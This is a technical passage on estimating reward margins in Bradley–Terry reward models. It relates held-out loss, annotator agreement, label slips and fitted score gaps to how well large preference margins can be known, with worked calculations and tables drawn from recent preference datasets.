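Bandit algorithms and SE-POPO concentrate their comparisons on good responses, so their data can leave the margins of bad responses very uncertain. A response that lost all of its 20 comparisons could be 5 or 15 units worse than the best response. This uncertainty doesn't hurt a policy that never produces that response. To estimate the margin, the learner would have to collect labels on intermediate responses, including poor ones.

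A strong KL penalty makes the size of the margins matter again. Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model produces equally often, with a true margin of 8, and a reward model puts the margin at 12. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the worse response a probability of 0.03%, and the error lowers the KL-regularized reward by only 0.0003. With β = 5, the optimal policy gives the worse response 17%, but the policy trained on the reward model gives it 8%, which lowers the KL-regularized reward by about 0.15. SE-POPO's theorem avoids this case by letting β go to zero.

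Margins also matter in the earlier choice between a gamble and a certain outcome, where the learner had no outcomes of intermediate reward to compare. With such outcomes, it could measure both margins in steps, using polynomially many comparisons.

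## How large is the constant for real preference data?

The reward ranges of 5 and 8 in earlier examples were only illustrations. A developer with a real dataset usually can't read the range directly from the labels because annotators typically compare each response only once, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out. The developer does have a held-out log-loss, the average loss on labeled pairs kept out of training.

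### From held-out loss to excess loss

Held-out loss is the excess log-loss plus the entropy of the labels, so it is only an upper limit on the excess, apart from sampling error. The entropy is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so the difference between two models' losses is the difference between their excesses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives losses of 0.62 and 0.57 nats for two models of 1,812 human preferences, where guessing gives 0.69. The worse model's excess is therefore between 0.05 and 0.62 nats, and the better model's could be zero.

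Repeated labels narrow this range a lot. If the first response wins with probability p, two independent labels on the pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the local slope. The disagreement rate D over many pairs therefore gives the average slope, D/2, and it also brackets the entropy. For a given D, average entropy is lowest when the pairs are a mixture of coin flips and certainties, and highest when they all have the same p:

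2D log 2 ≤ average entropy ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where 2p(1 − p) = D.

With D = 32%, the entropy is between 0.44 and 0.50 nats, so a held-out loss of 0.52 would leave an excess loss of 0.02 to 0.08. That range is still too wide to tell us much about saturated pairs, where fitting a reward difference of 5 instead of 8 adds only 0.005 nats.

Calculating each pair's entropy from its observed vote shares instead gives too low a result when there are few labels. Three labels on a fair coin flip give 0.48 nats on average instead of 0.69, which makes a reward model look worse than it is. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined this problem using emotion labels from about three people per text. The estimated lowest achievable error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the entropy estimator.

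Squared error is easier to correct. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring predictions against observed vote shares adds a constant to the squared error, equal to the sampling variance of the shares. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate that constant without bias. But reward errors at large margins barely change the squared probability error, so the correction helps least where κ is largest.

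The margin of a near-unanimous pair is hard to estimate from a few repeated labels. Three identical labels are compatible, at the 5% level, with up to a 63% chance that the next annotator disagrees. It takes 62 identical labels to show that a margin is above 3, and 447 to show that it is above 5. Pooling many pairs gives an average upset rate, but doesn't show whether the upsets are spread evenly or come from a few contested pairs.

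### From agreement to a margin

Datasets more often come with an agreement rate than with an entropy. Agreement between two annotators is lower than the probability that the better response wins. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the population's preferences. Two annotators then agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², so if all pairs are equally lopsided,

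p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)) and 1/slope = 2/(1 − a).

An agreement rate of 68% thus corresponds to a win probability of 80%, and a perfect reward model would predict individual labels correctly 80% of the time.

Three recent datasets give usable rates. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compares long research reports and leaves out pairs whose automated scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made 75 of their choices again after three days, without seeing their first answers. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students labeled responses in Chinese.

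| Labels | Agreement | Implied win probability | Implied margin | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, first choice "slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| *DeepResearch RewardBench*, before discussion | 63% | 75% | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, first choice "much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| *TaP* | about 80% | 89% | 2.1 | 10 |

Annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* reached about 85% agreement after discussing their answers. Converting that figure to a margin would give 2.4, but the conversion assumes independent labels, which these no longer were.

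One derivation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* assumes that each annotator always gives the same answer, so the randomness comes only from differences in taste between people. On that assumption, these ten people would have repeated all of their choices, but they chose the same response only 68% of the time. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

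The last column of the table is a lower bound on κ, because it is one over the average slope and κ depends on the smallest slope. An agreement rate of 68% could mean that every pair has a margin of 1.4, or that 64% of the pairs are coin flips and the other 36% are certain, with no limit on their margins. The lower bound still rules out some assumptions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 with no scale factor, as some theorems assume, agreement between independent annotators cannot exceed 61%.

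Other published figures are harder to convert to margins. Halpern and colleagues list the average share of annotators who chose the majority response. For a set of Reddit summaries with 7.6 labels per pair, this share is 84%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.7. For MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, it is 63%. Four independent labels with a shared win probability would average at least 69%, the value for fair coin flips, so the MultiPref figure cannot be converted to a margin.

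Cohen's kappa, which is unrelated to the κ used here, measures agreement between annotators corrected for chance, and it does not translate into a win probability either. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs and agreed on 199, but their Cohen's kappa was 0 because one of them had accepted every pair.

Filtering makes high values even less informative. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that keeping the three most similar annotations and removing untrusted annotators helped raise a weighted version of the statistic from 0.465 to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 after similar filtering that also dropped samples with large remaining disagreements.

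Such processing changes the margins that a reward model learns. If a response wins 80% of single votes, it wins 90% of three-person majority votes. The log-odds rise from 1.4 to 2.2 although nobody's preferences have changed.

### How slips cap the observed margin

Suppose annotators record the wrong response 2% of the time, whatever the pair. The better response then wins with probability

0.02 + 0.96σ(Δ*),

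which never exceeds 98%. The observed log-odds therefore cannot exceed log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, and the inverse slope there is 51. If annotators instead guess at random 2% of the time, half of the guesses are right, and the limits are 4.6 and 101. With wrong answers 5% of the time, they are 2.9 and 21.

If 2% of labels are flipped by mistake, true margins of 5 and 8 appear in the labels as log-odds of 3.6 and 3.9. A reward model that fits these labels well would have a κ of at most about 51, however large the true rewards are, but its margins would match the log-odds of the labels rather than the true reward margins.

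Slips make the true margin much harder to recover. At a true margin of 8, the upset rate is 2.03%, compared with 2% at an infinite margin, so a tiny error in the assumed slip rate hides the difference. Even if the slip rate is known exactly, an unbiased estimate from n labels on the pair has a variance of at least 192,000/n, compared with 2,983/n without slips. The variance now grows like κ² because slips stop the label variance from shrinking as the margin grows, so the second factor of κ is no longer just an artefact of the proof, as it was for clean labels.

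Comparisons with intermediate responses can reveal the cap. With the same slip rate, four steps with true margins of 2 have observed log-odds of about 1.9 each and 7.4 in total, while comparing the first and last responses directly gives 3.9. No Bradley–Terry model can fit both results, because its log-odds must add up across steps.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in preference rather than mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposing preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreements they examined came from matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt. Such disagreements are part of the population's true win probability, so correcting for them as noise would exaggerate the margins.

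### Lopsided pairs and correct answers

The choice of pairs can make preferences far more certain. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses beat those of a 0.5-billion-parameter one 98–99% of the time on two datasets, or log-odds of 3.9 to 4.6. The larger Qwen model beats an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only 72–75% of the time, or log-odds of about 1.

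Some developers deliberately pair responses of very different quality. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) pairs the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. In 93% of its 245,898 pairs, an automated judge's scores differ by at least 3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These points are not log-odds, but a dataset built this way probably has a much larger reward range than one that pairs closely matched responses.

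When a fixed rule determines the label, the margin may have no useful upper limit. Lambert describes Bradley–Terry models trained on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. If an automatic checker supplies the labels and is always right, the true log-odds are infinite, and the fitted margins depend on the model's cap, its regularization and when training stops.

AI judges applying explicit criteria come close to this. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference labels from independent AI annotations, and only 15 of 1,220 pairs reversed direction. If the judges' errors were independent, this reversal rate would imply a typical margin of about 5 and an inverse slope of about 160. Judges that share mistakes would agree just as often at smaller margins.

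People are less consistent even about correctness. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts all gave the same yes-or-no verdict on a response's correctness 61% of the time, and 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. Agreement of 75% corresponds to each expert having a 91% chance of giving the more common verdict, or log-odds of 2.3. So a prompt with one correct answer may produce near-certain labels from a checker but only moderately lopsided ones from people.

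### Score gaps in released reward models

One could try to estimate the range from a trained reward model's scores. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward's two scores differed by 7.33 on average. If that gap were a Bradley–Terry margin, the sigmoid's inverse slope there would be about 1,500. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the average gap was still 3.48, which under the same assumption would mean a 97% preference.

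These gaps can't be read directly as log-odds, because the model was trained with both Bradley–Terry loss and regression on ratings. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a pure Bradley–Terry model, gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 84% (log-odds of 1.7) on the first group and 76% (log-odds of 1.2) on the ties. Two strong reward models therefore give very different estimates of the range for the same data.

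*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) also documents models that give different scores to equally good responses, on a benchmark subset where prompts have several acceptable answers. Grouping similar scores improved the balance between recognizing ties and detecting real differences for every model tested.

Large reward gaps are weak evidence of large true margins, because log-loss constrains large gaps least. The size of these gaps depends heavily on regularization, training length and the parameters each pair shares with other pairs.

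### Checking the margins band by band

A developer can learn more by sorting held-out pairs by absolute fitted margin and reporting the shares above 3 and above 5. The error bound for each band should then use that band's own κ and divide the overall bound on D² by the band's share of the pairs.

The table does this for a hypothetical reward model with 100,000 training comparisons, a million candidate reward functions and a 5% failure probability. It assumes the true margins in each band also stay below the band's upper edge.

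| Fitted margin | Share of pairs | κ at the upper edge | Bound on root-mean-square margin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 80% | 22 | 0.21 |
| 3 to 5 | 15% | 150 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 8 | 5% | 2,983 | 9.9 |

A single bound with R = 8 would give 2.2 for the whole dataset, which would obscure that the rewards are accurate for most of the data and nearly unconstrained in the top band.

Counting upsets tests the fitted margins without relying on the size of the class. Suppose the top band has 500 held-out pairs with fitted margins of about 6. The model predicts about one upset. If there are 10, the observed log-odds are about 3.9, so the fitted margins are too high by about 2. This error adds only 0.0012 nats to the held-out loss over all 10,000 pairs, which sampling noise can easily hide. If there are no upsets, the average upset rate is probably below 0.6%, which supports log-odds above about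 5 but sets no upper limit.

A model can predict the right number of upsets and still give the wrong margins for individual pairs. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that errors can cancel when predictions are pooled. If a model predicts 80% for a group in which half the pairs are 60–40 and half are certain, its upset count is right even though nearly every margin is wrong. They also find that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but imperfectly with benchmark accuracy, so an accuracy score cannot replace the upset count.

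No published study appears to report what share of a released reward model's margins lies beyond 3 or beyond 5. Confirming a true margin above 5 would take hundreds of repeated human labels per pair, and no study appears to have collected that many.
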